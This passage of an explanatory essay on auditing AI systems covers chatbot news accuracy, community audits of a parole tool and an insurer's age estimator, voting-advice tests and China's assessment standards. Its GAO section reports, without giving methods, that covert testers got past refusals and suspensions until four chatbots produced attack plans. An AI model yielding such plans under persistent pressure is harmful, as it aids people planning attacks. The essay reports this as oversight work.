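Finding out why an answer changed is harder. If a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time and each day is independent of the last, the chance that it gets a question wrong five days running, starting on a given day, is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000. But with 22 questions, five models and 70 days, about two runs of five or more wrong answers would occur by chance, and an auditor who sees one could wrongly conclude that the company has changed the product. Real answers are also not independent from day to day, since the search tool may keep finding the same outdated page, so long runs are even more common.

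The pattern across questions and models is better evidence of why answers changed than any single run. If one chatbot's answers to many questions change on the same day while its rivals' don't, the company has probably changed the product. If every chatbot changes its answer to one question in the same week, the more likely cause is a new law or a news story that all their search tools found. Auditors can also ask each question several times a day to measure random variation directly. Where an API offers a dated version of a model that the company promises not to alter, auditors can use it as a control. If that version's answers change too, the cause is something other than a new model.

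*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, offers a more formal method. Item response theory, which comes from exam design, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The probability is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, and 73 percent when ability is one unit higher and a is 1. An auditor who knows these values can work out which questions a model should get right, and can see when a product departs from its earlier results by failing easy questions while passing hard ones.

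Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted such models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, and showed that the method can detect a change of model behind an API. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score. To use the method, Full Fact would first need answers from many models to estimate how hard its own questions are. The method also could not show whether a company's change had made the model worse or only different.

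### How 22 broadcasters shared one test

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested AI assistants in far more languages but at only one point in time. For their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The broadcasters all asked the same 30 core questions, including "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Eighteen of them translated the questions, and some added their own about local news.

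Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, each broadcaster put every question to each assistant in a new chat. Finland's broadcaster did so in both Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets of 120 answers, or 2,760 in all. The broadcasters excluded refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody was available to mark, which left 2,709.

Journalists then marked the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They assessed accuracy (including of quotations), sources, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and "editorialization", or adding a point of view that the cited source does not contain. On each criterion they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, an issue was significant if it could materially mislead a reader. The central team gave everyone the same definitions, worked examples and briefing videos, and told them to judge each answer by the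 facts on the day the assistant gave it.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers, and an issue of some kind in 81 percent. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 percent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and context at 14 percent. In late May 2025, weeks after Pope Francis died and Leo XIV succeeded him, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, and Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death.

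The table below shows the share of each assistant's answers that had significant issues. The accuracy and context rows, and some of the quotation figures, are calculated from counts that the EBU and BBC published.

| Significant issues (%) | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 |
| Sources | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 |
| Factual accuracy, leaving out quotations | 20 | 18 | 14 | 16 |
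| Quotations, among answers that contained any | 11 | 4 | 20 | 11 |
| Context | 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 |

Gemini did worst overall because its sources were often missing or didn't support its claims. On factual accuracy alone, it did slightly better than the other three. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant problem would fall from 45 percent to about 34. The broadcasters were right to count bad sources as problems, since a reader can't check a claim without a good source. But news stories that reduce the study to "45 percent wrong" give a figure more than twice the share of answers with a significant inaccuracy.

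The quality checks tended to favor the assistants. Each broadcaster's project team reviewed every significant issue to check that the journalist had supported it with evidence and classified it correctly. This kind of review can remove unfair criticisms but not find errors the journalist missed.

The broadcasters also had an interest in the result. They compete with chatbots for audiences, and the report calls for more control over how AI companies use their work and for regulators to consider the prominence of public broadcasters' content. Hiding the assistants' names keeps journalists from favoring one company, but they could still share a dislike of all four. That would matter most for context and editorialization, where journalists have to use judgment, and much less for simple facts such as the name of the pope.

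The study was not designed to rank languages. Different journalists marked the answers in each language, so a higher error rate in one might only reflect stricter marking. EBU and BBC noted that the assistants linked to specific sources more consistently in English, and they recommended a study designed for comparison. Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics* was designed to measure differences between countries, with experts judging answers from eight free chatbots in 15 countries.

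### Whether the assistants had improved

The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* describes the BBC's own earlier test. In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists marked answers to 100 news questions and found significant issues in 51 percent of the answers. In the 2025 study, 37 percent of the BBC's set of answers had significant issues.

Chance would not easily explain a drop of 14 points. The first round had 362 answers and the second 237, so the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points either way if each answer is independent. The share of answers with significant inaccuracies fell from 31 to 25 percent, but the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so accuracy may not have improved.

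Even the larger drop doesn't show that the same products had improved, because the BBC also changed the versions it tested and the questions it asked. The first round used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the second used free ones, which would tend to hide an improvement. The organizers also had to settle the second round's questions further in advance to coordinate 22 broadcasters, so fewer were about developing stories. Assistants are known to handle those stories badly, so this change would tend to exaggerate an improvement. Asking some identical questions in both rounds would have helped, at least for facts that had not changed.

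When the study came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue it on a rolling basis. In July 2026 the EBU was still using the October 2025 figures at an event in Geneva, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The 45 percent figure describes four products well as they were in the spring of 2025, but it is a poor guide to what people use now, because both the audience and the products have changed. The share of people using chatbots for news rose from 7 percent in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey to 10 percent in 2026. ChatGPT's free default was GPT-4o during the test, but OpenAI had moved to a version of GPT-5 before the report came out, and by June 2026 ISD was testing GPT-5.5.

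### Labor, secrecy and the companies' replies

The broadcasters' method is hard to repeat because it needs so many people. The 271 journalists marked 3,062 answers, about 11 each, including answers to local questions. Some said a single answer could take several hours to check. Even at an average of one hour per answer, the marking would take about 3,000 hours, not counting quality checks. The EBU and BBC acknowledged that they would have to rely less on human reviewers to make the study a regular benchmark.

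Full Fact's 22 questions, put to five models every day for ten weeks, would produce 7,700 answers. That is more than twice the broadcasters' total, but each answer should take much less work to check, since a fact-checker can research a question once and then look for changes in the answers from day to day. The trade-off is narrower coverage. The results cover only British questions, and 22 questions are too few for a precise overall error rate, no matter how often Full Fact asks them.

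The same limit applies to the broadcasters, though less severely. Not counting problems with sources, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 9 percent for a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup to 48 percent for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Because the rates vary this much, the margin of error depends more on the number of questions (30) than on the number of answers (2,709). The margin is less than 2 percentage points if every answer is treated as independent, but roughly 4 if the questions are treated as a random sample of similar news questions, judging from the rates the EBU and BBC published for the best and worst questions.

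The broadcasters published many of their questions after the test was over, so this did not harm the results. Full Fact printed its questions and reference answers in an appendix, and promises on the project's web page, *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, to publish the results in full. This lets critics check the marking, but it also lets companies prepare for the further reports that Full Fact plans. New questions would guard against that, but only repeating the old ones can show whether a particular answer has changed.

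Each of the companies' usual replies works better against one project than the other. The EBU and BBC tested the consumer products, so a company can't say that the testers bypassed its app's safeguards, as Anthropic did over the US election study. Full Fact used APIs in its earlier trial and acknowledged that the apps might answer differently. OpenAI could fairly have replied that it had already replaced the model the broadcasters tested, but that would be a weaker reply to a daily test. The broadcasters invited developers to formal talks on standards and asked them to publish their own results by language and market, which would let outsiders compare a company's claims with their own tests in, say, Czech or Georgian.

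### Whether the questions resemble ordinary use

Journalists and fact-checkers often work on disputed claims, so their questions may be harder than those people normally ask. OpenAI made a similar objection to NPR's test before the midterms. The objection applies less to the broadcasters, who started from the most common searches by BBC audiences, added data from the EBU, and kept the searchers' wording. They did not choose questions for their difficulty or try to trick the assistants.

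However, they filtered the list to favor questions that the most broadcasters had covered, so that the assistants would have material to draw on. Many broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks that normally keep AI companies off their websites. Both choices, along with the shortage of developing stories, probably made the test easier than ordinary use.

The objection applies better to the wording of the prompts. Broadcasters began each question with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible," which few people would type. The instruction let them see how assistants treated their journalism, but it may have caused some of the errors. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini took a joke from one of the broadcaster's comedy segments and presented it as fact. It might not have used the segment if it hadn't been asked for Radio France sources. The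 EBU and BBC found that the assistants still drew on other publishers, so the effect may have been small. They could measure it by omitting the instruction from a random half of the questions. The toolkit they published with the study lists oversensitivity to prompt wording among the assistants' faults, which is another reason to run that test.

Real searches may also differ from conversations with a chatbot, which is a limitation of both the broadcasters' tests and Gardner's. The broadcasters opened a new chat for every question, so they measured only the first answer.

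How often people ask each question also matters. The broadcasters' average counts the World Cup and trade war questions equally, and together they give a rate of 28.5 percent. If people asked about the World Cup nine times as often as about the trade war, users would experience a rate of about 13 percent. Only the companies have the records needed to work out these weights. Outsiders would need figures like the one Anthropic gave for voting advice, but for many kinds of question, and some way to check them.

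Tests built around everyday needs have also found errors. Which?, the British consumer group, asked AI tools ordinary consumer questions and found what its technology expert called "far too many inaccuracies and misleading statements," particularly on financial and legal matters. ODI modeled its questions on what people ask the government about benefits, taxes, immigration and employment. Journalists' choice of questions therefore doesn't fully explain the errors, but it is still a good reason not to read 45 percent as the chance that a user's next answer will have a serious problem.

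For other findings, whether the questions are typical hardly matters. If a chatbot gives Scottish users the English rule, those users are misinformed even if they make up a tiny share of its traffic. An average weighted by use could make matters worse for them, because their questions would barely affect the score. If a chatbot changes its answer overnight but the facts have not changed, at least one of the two answers needs correcting, even if people rarely ask the question.

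## Audits led by the people a system affects

Unlike ChatGPT, many systems that influence parole, benefits or insurance have no API, and some have no public page at all. A prisoner, for example, can't run test cases through the software that rates their risk of reoffending. The letters, scores, prices and refusals that people receive may be the best evidence an outsider can get. In a community-led audit, the people affected work with technical researchers to choose what to test and to collect the data.

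The Eticas Foundation, whose members come from Europe, the US and Latin America, has published several such audits and used them in a 2026 guide. According to Eticas' *Latest News* page, the guide covers seven use cases in four countries over nearly a decade, though the same page gives a total of only five completed audits.

*Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, divides the work into nine steps, from choosing a system to recommending changes. Suppose a city uses software to pick which benefit claims to check for fraud, and an association of single parents suspects the software singles out its members. The auditors listen to members and choose a harm they can measure, here the chance of being checked. They identify everyone involved, including the software's supplier and the caseworkers, and work out which data they can lawfully obtain. Members collect their letters from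 the city. In the EU, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also entitles each member to a copy of the personal data the city holds on them. The auditors then compare the members' records with the city's published statistics. If the city checked 10 percent of all claimants but 36 percent of the members who sent in records, the auditors need to explain the difference before they publish.

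When a system serves customers, auditors can also approach it as customers. They can use sock puppets or ask real people to follow a script, which Galdon-Clavell and colleagues call the experimental user method.

Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise auditors to agree with the community in advance on how it will use the results, for example in a lawsuit or a campaign. This makes it more likely that somebody will act on the audit. But it also gives the auditors a reason to hope they find harm, so outside checks on their figures are especially valuable.

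### A parole tool that two teams audited

One of Eticas' audits, of RisCanvi, has had such a check. Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, harm themselves, commit violence in prison or break the terms of their sentence. It has a short screening version and a full version with 43 risk factors, such as education and history of violence. Judges see its conclusions when they consider parole. A justice department official told AlgorithmWatch that the tool had gone eleven years without an external audit (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*).

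Eticas published its audit in 2024 with Irídia, a group that defends prisoners' rights. Irídia helped find and interview prisoners, prison workers and other professionals. Prisoners were the group least aware that the tool existed, and prison workers said they didn't know how it worked and didn't feel able to contradict it. According to Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, staff changed the tool's rating in fewer than 5 percent of cases. That is consistent with the workers' accounts, but staff may also have left ratings unchanged because they agreed with them.

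For the statistical part of its audit, Eticas used the only public data set it could find, which covered 3,600 prisoners released in 2015, according to Desmarais (2024), in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*. As of 2022, the tool, RisCanvi, had affected the cases of 7,713 prisoners. Eticas compared the public data with RisCanvi's risk factors, using proxies for information it lacked, and described the tool's outcomes as statistically random. But poor proxies obscure any real link between a score and what the prisoner later did, so this method can make a tool look more random than it is.

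Dribia, a Spanish data company, had completed its own audit five months earlier, using the justice department's records. Dribia's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024) measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen prisoner who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. These are Dribia's results for the full version:

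| Risk | AUC | Rated high, among those who did it | Rated high, among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | 0.65 | 19% | 6% |
| Violent reoffending | 0.68 | 28% | 10% |
| Violence in prison | 0.75 | 56% | 21% |
| Self-directed violence | 0.80 | 49% | 12% |
| Breaking the terms of the sentence | 0.64 | 44% | 24% |

The tool's outcomes are therefore not random. Prisoners who reoffended were about three times as likely as others to have a high rating. But 81 percent of reoffenders had a low or medium rating. If 50 of 1,000 prisoners reoffended, in line with the rate of about 5 percent that Dribia mentions, RisCanvi would rate about 70 of the 1,000 as high-risk. Only nine of those 70 would reoffend, so a judge who read "high risk" as "will probably reoffend" would usually be wrong.

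The word "random" better fits the screening version's ratings of the risk that a prisoner will break the terms of a sentence. Their AUC was 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, and none of the prisoners who later broke those terms had received a high rating. Dribia's figures don't account for the fact that a high screening score for another risk can trigger the full assessment.

Dribia also disagreed with Eticas about fairness. Eticas concluded that RisCanvi does not meet the required standards, while Dribia found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version. The screening version did worse, missing a larger share of the women, foreigners and people under 30 who harmed themselves and making more errors about whether foreigners would reoffend. Dribia and Eticas agreed most clearly on secrecy. The software had no documentation, and any change to it depended on one consultant at an outside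 supplier.

The justice department did not reply to Desmarais before publication, but Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who began developing RisCanvi at the University of Barcelona in 2009, did. He said that the tool reduces the department's errors in releasing prisoners, and that it had changed substantially since 2015, the year of Eticas' data. His second point is a fair objection to Eticas' figures. Dribia had records up to 2020, but its reoffending results only partly answer the objection because they come from a much smaller data set than its other results.

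In both audits, the tool's predictions are also hard to separate from their effects. If a high rating leads to closer supervision that prevents a crime, the rating will look like a mistake.

An audit of the scores also leaves out prisoners who have no score. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violence in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, and 79 percent of them had no valid risk assessment at the time. A more accurate algorithm would have made no difference for those prisoners. The Catalan government planned to update RisCanvi in 2025, but both audits were out by then, so it is hard to tell whether either one led to the decision.

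### Adult women whom an insurer's tool took for children

Azul, a tool from Zurich Insurance in Spain, used a webcam to estimate a customer's age, body mass index and smoking status, then quoted a price for life insurance. Auditors could use it as any customer would. Cedown Jerez, an association that supports people with Down syndrome, helped recruit 20 participants with the condition for Eticas' *Invisible No More* (2023). Eticas compared them with 20 people without Down syndrome. Everyone in both groups was aged 19 to 32.

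Azul misjudged age by an average of 7.19 years in the group with Down syndrome and 4.45 years in the comparison group. (Eticas mislabels both figures as percentages.) Azul estimated that a 24-year-old woman was 8 and that a 23-year-old woman was 5. Nobody in the comparison group got an estimate below 19.

Eticas ran no significance test. If Azul's errors follow a bell curve centered on the true age, the margin of error on the 2.7-year gap is about 2.8 years, so chance could explain the gap. Chance could also explain why both women were in the same group. If theirs were the only two such errors among the 40 participants, both would be in the group with Down syndrome about one time in four.

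The test proved that Azul could mistake an adult with Down syndrome for a small child, because a single case is enough for that. Azul made this mistake with two of the eight women with Down syndrome, or 25 percent, but eight women are too few to show how often it happens. The true rate could be anywhere between about 3 and 65 percent.

The report has other weaknesses. Its example of overestimation is a man with a BMI of 37.9 whom Azul put at 30.4, which is an underestimate. It also warns of unfair premiums, but it compares age and BMI, not the prices Azul quoted. Azul asked customers to confirm its estimates before it showed a price, so the financial harm depends on whether they could easily correct a wrong one. The report contains no reply from Zurich.

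Eticas also tested DeepFace, a free software package, on 60 internet photographs of people with Down syndrome and 60 of famous people without it. DeepFace classified 43 percent of the women with Down syndrome as women, compared with 80 percent of the other women. It classified every man correctly. With 30 women in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the two sets of photographs differed in more than Down syndrome. Developers had trained the software largely on pictures of celebrities, so it may have had an advantage with famous faces. The photographs of people with Down syndrome included children as young as 4, whereas the youngest person in the other set was 17. Eticas also reports that the software was 97 percent accurate on the famous faces, but its own results for men and women imply 90 percent. Eticas may have used the wrong number, since 97 percent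 is the accuracy it quotes elsewhere for the software's original test.

### Ride-hailing in Roma neighborhoods

Eticas needed to know where Roma neighborhoods were before it could test whether ride-hailing companies give them worse service. Many Roma in Spain live in informal settlements at the edges of cities, and official records of the locations are lacking. Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which has worked with Roma communities for years, shared its own data. Eticas reported that a ride-hailing service was unavailable 27 percent of the time in Roma neighborhoods.

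The strength of this evidence depends on which neighborhoods are compared. Drivers may be scarce on the outskirts of a city regardless of who lives there. Suppose the service was unavailable 10 percent of the time in the city center and 25 percent of the time in other outlying neighborhoods at the same hours. Distance from the center could then explain 15 of the 17 percentage points between the center and the Roma neighborhoods. The number of neighborhoods tested matters more than the number of ride requests, since 50 requests from one settlement on one evening may all fail for the same reason.

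A company's software could give Roma customers worse service even if it doesn't use ethnicity, because such software relies heavily on past journeys in each area. If drivers have avoided a settlement for years, the software may predict little demand there and send few cars.

In an earlier audit of Uber, Cabify and Bolt, Eticas worked with two organizations from the taxi trade, Observatorio TAS and Taxi Project. Eticas' *(Un)Fairness in Mobility* reports price-fixing on five of eight trips. Computer Weekly more cautiously describes apparent price collusion on some vital routes. Prices could also move together without collusion, because rain or a football match raises demand for all three companies.

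Eticas also reports a correlation of 0.37 between price and income, "with higher fares in low-income areas." A positive correlation would normally mean higher fares in richer areas, so the summary needs an explanation of how Eticas calculated the figure. In either direction, a correlation of that size would account for only about 14 percent of the variation in prices.

Taxi drivers compete with these companies, just as the broadcasters who tested AI assistants compete with chatbots for audiences. *Collusion and discriminatory practices by urban transportation platforms* (Vink, 2023) describes the audit as pre-litigation research and says Taxi Project was preparing a submission to Spain's competition authority. The drivers' interest is a reason to check the figures but not to dismiss them. A regulator with access to the pricing records could test whether the companies' algorithms responded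 to one another or to the same demand.

### Tools that let ordinary users audit

Eticas' researchers designed these tests with community organizations, while other researchers have built tools that let individual users look for problems themselves. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues at Stanford tested one such tool, IndieLabel, on a model that scores online comments for toxicity. After a user rates a small number of comments, the tool combines those ratings with other people's to predict how the user would rate a much larger set. It then shows where the predictions differ most from the model's scores.

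Seventeen people without technical training used IndieLabel to audit a model. They found problems that experts had already reported and some that earlier audits had largely overlooked. The model failed to flag veiled hate that reinforces a stigma, and it wrongly flagged slurs that the groups they once targeted had reclaimed. An outside expert might also score a comment containing a reclaimed slur as abuse, whereas someone from the group might spot the mistake at once.

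The tool estimates one person's opinions, so a disagreement with the model could come from an error in the estimate. Users need to read the disputed comments before reporting a problem. Seventeen people also can't show how many others would agree with them, but researchers could test a finding on a larger scale, for example by collecting 200 comments that use reclaimed slurs and asking a broader sample of the group to mark them.

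WeAudit, a tool that Wesley Deng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2025, helps users audit generative AI. Users investigate a system's outputs individually and together, then report any harms to developers. Deng and colleagues ran a three-week study with users and interviewed industry developers of generative AI. They examined whether the tool helped users notice harms and explain them in ways developers could act on, not how common the harms were.

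Galdon-Clavell and colleagues object that user audits can leave most of the work to individuals who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case, and that groups with poor access to digital technology may be unable to take part. An audit tool that reaches only confident internet users will tend to record those users' problems.

### Volunteers, privacy and unpaid work

An audit that relies on volunteers can find a disparity where none exists. In the fraud-check example, suppose the city has checked 100 of 1,000 single parents, the same 10 percent rate as for everyone else. If half of those checked send in their records but only a tenth of the others do, the auditors will receive 50 records with a check and 90 without. They will calculate that the city checked 36 percent of single parents instead of 10 percent.

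The auditors could address this by drawing names at random from the association's membership list and following up with those who don't reply, or by obtaining the city's total for all single parents. Recruiting more volunteers would not fix it. The Azul test was less prone to this kind of error because few participants would have known beforehand how the software would judge their faces. Its main weakness was its small number of participants.

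These audits also collect information that could hurt the people who provide it. The GDPR treats data on health and ethnic origin as sensitive. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend written consent that explains what the auditors will collect, how long they will keep it and who will see it. They also advise auditors to remove names, replace exact figures with ranges, and leave out the highest and lowest values, which can identify someone.

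These precautions can conflict with the purpose of an audit. The most important Azul results were the extreme ones, and Eticas published the exact ages of the two women and named the association that had recruited them. People who know the association's members might be able to identify the women. Eticas also criticized Azul for treating a click on a "More Information" button as consent to process a customer's face, but its own participants had to click that button to take part, though they could skip the request for a name and email address.

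A map of Roma settlements is harder to share. Other researchers would need the locations to repeat the audit, but publishing them could help people harass or evict the residents. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues suggest publishing only combined or artificial data and letting researchers apply for a license to use the original data. This keeps independent checks possible, though whoever controls access could turn away a critic.

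Community organizations also do much of the work. Irídia helped conduct interviews, Cedown Jerez recruited participants, and Fundación Secretariado Gitano supplied data gathered through years of contact with Roma communities. *Collaborate with us* (2025), Eticas' invitation to new partners, asks for two or three initial meetings and possibly help finding data. It offers reports, presentations and educational material in return, but does not mention payment. Paying participants would make it easier for people on low incomes to take part, but the payment should not depend on what they report.

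Funding affects which audits take place and whether anyone repeats them. mySociety's *Community-led AI audits* describes a partnership with Eticas as EU-funded. Eticas says researchers have published fewer than twenty independent audits of deployed AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in the past decade. Even where a grant pays for a first audit, the community may have no money for a second when the system changes. The Azul test would be cheap to repeat, since it needs only a webcam and willing participants. Auditing a new version of RisCanvi would require new records of who reoffended, which take years to accumulate. Dribia recommended that the Catalan government publish anonymized data and the algorithm's code, and report on accuracy and bias at least every six months. With that information, Irídia could check a new version without relying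 on proxies.

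## Tests by national bodies

Some state bodies have tested chatbots much as the charities and broadcasters did. Before the Dutch general election of October 29, 2025, the country's data protection authority, which also coordinates algorithm supervision, examined whether chatbots could tell people which party to vote for.

### Voting advice in the Netherlands

Dutch voters already had two trusted online tools for choosing a party, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. A voter responds to about 30 political statements, and the tool shows which parties have the most similar views. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes how the authority used these statements to create fictitious voters, each matching the profile of one party. It asked four chatbots to name the three best parties for each voter, then compared their advice with the party that the voter's profile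 matched.

According to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, and there were 200 profiles for each party in parliament.

The chatbots put one of two parties first in more than 56 percent of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80 percent, according to the authority's press release, *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). Dutch News reported in *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) that the two were the far-right PVV, with 30 percent of first choices, and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, with 25 percent. Parties closer to the middle, such as the right-leaning VVD and the center-left D66, came first much less often, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). Four other parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost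 never came first, even when a profile exactly matched their views.

The test used the same number of profiles for each of the 15 parties then in parliament, so a perfect adviser would put those two first about 13 percent of the time. This means that at least 43 percent of all first choices must have gone to one of the two when the profile was built for another party. For the most skewed chatbot, the figure is at least 67 percent. Some of these errors were probably small, since parties on the same side of politics agree on many statements. The headline figure also counts only first choices, so a voter whose own party came second is treated the same as one whose party didn't appear at all.

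The authority called the pattern a "vacuum cleaner effect". Its project manager, Joost van der Burgt, suggested to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot picks whichever party looks like a safe choice at that end of the political spectrum. This explanation is plausible, but the test could not confirm it.

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, used a design that gives more evidence about the cause. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short passages explaining parties' positions, based on data from StemWijzer and its German counterpart, Wahl-O-Mat, and asked where each party stood. In the German tests, the models scored on average 97 percent when the passage was clear, 86 percent when it was missing, 85 percent when it was vague, and 80 percent when a second passage contradicted it. The results also shifted when the researchers replaced a party's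 name with a label such as "Party A," which suggests that the models fill gaps with what they already associate with the party. The Dutch authority could repeat its test with the parties' positions attached to each request. If the skew disappeared, the likely cause would be poor knowledge of the smaller parties.

In response to the results of the Dutch test, the authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice, asked the companies to stop their chatbots from giving it, and argued that systems that do give it should meet the strict requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. In February 2026 it wrote that the measures companies had announced often did not work, and repeated its warning for the coming municipal elections. The warning matters most for younger voters. University of Amsterdam (2025) reported a survey in which 17.2 percent of people aged 18 to 34 said they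 were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9 percent of those 55 and older.

### Whether voters would be better off without the advice

The Dutch test compared chatbots with voting tools, but many people use neither. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) compared a chatbot's advice with the votes that 6,022 survey respondents cast in Germany's 2025 federal election. The respondents had placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash only these positions and ratings and required it to recommend a party.

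They then measured the voter's agreement with each party, which political scientists call congruence:

Congruence = −(w₁|x₁ − z₁| + w₂|x₂ − z₂| + w₃|x₃ − z₃|)

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position according to a 2024 survey of experts, and w is the importance the voter gives the issue. A score of zero means perfect agreement. Suppose a voter stands at 8, 4 and 3 on the three issues and rates their importance at 5, 2 and 4. A party at 7, 6 and 3 scores −(5 + 4 + 0), or −9. A party at 4, 4 and 6 scores −(20 + 0 + 12), or −32. If the voter had chosen the second party and Gemini recommended the first, following the advice would raise the voter's score by 23 points.

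For a slim majority of respondents, Gemini recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. Its advice risked a worse match in just over 10 percent of cases. The benefit was larger for people with little formal education or little interest in politics. Gemini's recommendation matched the formula's top choice for just under 70 percent of respondents. However, it recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and BSW.

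Three issues are a weak basis for choosing a party, and Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that people vote for many other reasons. They also tested only one model, a year after the Dutch election. But their results are compatible with the Dutch ones. A sample of real voters contains few supporters of small parties, so a chatbot can fail nearly all of them and still do well on average. The Dutch authority gave every party the same number of profiles, which makes that failure easy to see but doesn't measure the effect on the whole electorate. Researchers affiliated with Denmark's national centre for AI in society have also found that chatbots tend to favor certain parties, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

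The German results complicate the authority's request that companies block voting advice. Blocking it would stop chatbots from pushing voters toward the PVV or the AfD, but also from helping poorly informed voters find a party that better matches their views. The authority would send those voters to StemWijzer or Kieskompas. Atkinson and Saproza point out that the heaviest users of such tools are young, highly educated and very interested in politics, so the people who most need help are the least likely to use them. A chatbot could instead explain where the parties stand without recommending one. Peters and colleagues found that models explain party positions well when they have clear evidence.

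### Covert tests by the US Congress's auditors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, tested undercover in spring 2026 whether chatbots would give dangerous information to someone who meant to misuse it. It published its report on October 16 and released it to the public on November 18. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), staff consulted experts and chose two scenarios, used usage statistics to identify the four most popular services, and assigned each service to a scenario at random.

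GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four services produced usable harmful information in less than 12 hours. The requests triggered safeguards every time, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but the testers got past them. GAO then checked the material through its own research and interviews with experts. This step is essential because a chatbot can produce something that looks dangerous to a layperson but would not work.

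The test proves that each service's safeguards can fail, because one case is enough to show that, as it was with Zurich's insurance tool. But one success in one trial gives almost no information about how often they fail. The success rate for similar attempts on that service could be anywhere from about 3 to 100 percent. If all four services were equally easy to misuse, the four results together would be compatible with any rate above about 40 percent.

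Those rates would apply only to determined attempts by GAO's investigators, who may be more or less skilled than most people with bad intentions. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The 12-hour figure is also hard to compare with a single question, because a tester can make many requests in that time, and a service that refused 99 percent of them could still fail the test.

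To estimate a rate, GAO could recruit 50 testers of similar ability for each service and give them all the same time limit. If 10 of the 50 succeeded, the rate would be 20 percent, with a margin of error of about 11 points. If only 2 of 50 succeeded after the company changed its safeguards, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance. At 12 hours per tester, one round on four services would take up to 2,400 hours, not counting the time experts would need to check the results.

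GAO points out that the information was not new, but that the services assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. It could also test that estimate by giving similar people the same task with only a search engine. Without such a comparison group, the tests show that chatbots can supply harmful information, but not how much they add to what a determined person could already do.

The tests also can't be used to rank the companies. GAO ran only one test on each service, and the two scenarios may not have been equally difficult. It also replaced the services' names with the letters A to D in its results, which discourages readers from treating a single trial as a ranking but spares each company from answering for a particular failure. Company officials generally said they would keep improving safety, which doesn't commit any of them to a specific fix. The companies also had about five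 months to change their products before the public saw the results.

### China's question banks

In China, a company has to pass tests before it can offer many generative AI services to the public, so the tests are a condition of release rather than spot checks. The government's Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, require these services to uphold "core socialist values." Companies whose services could influence public opinion must assess the security of those services and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

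The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 has set out the assessment since November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers political risks, such as inciting the subversion of state power. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

The company prepares three banks of questions. The largest has at least 2,000 questions covering all the risks. Human reviewers mark a sample of at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The second bank has at least 500 questions that the service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled. The third has at least 500 questions that the service should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history and culture, and the service may refuse no more than 5 percent.

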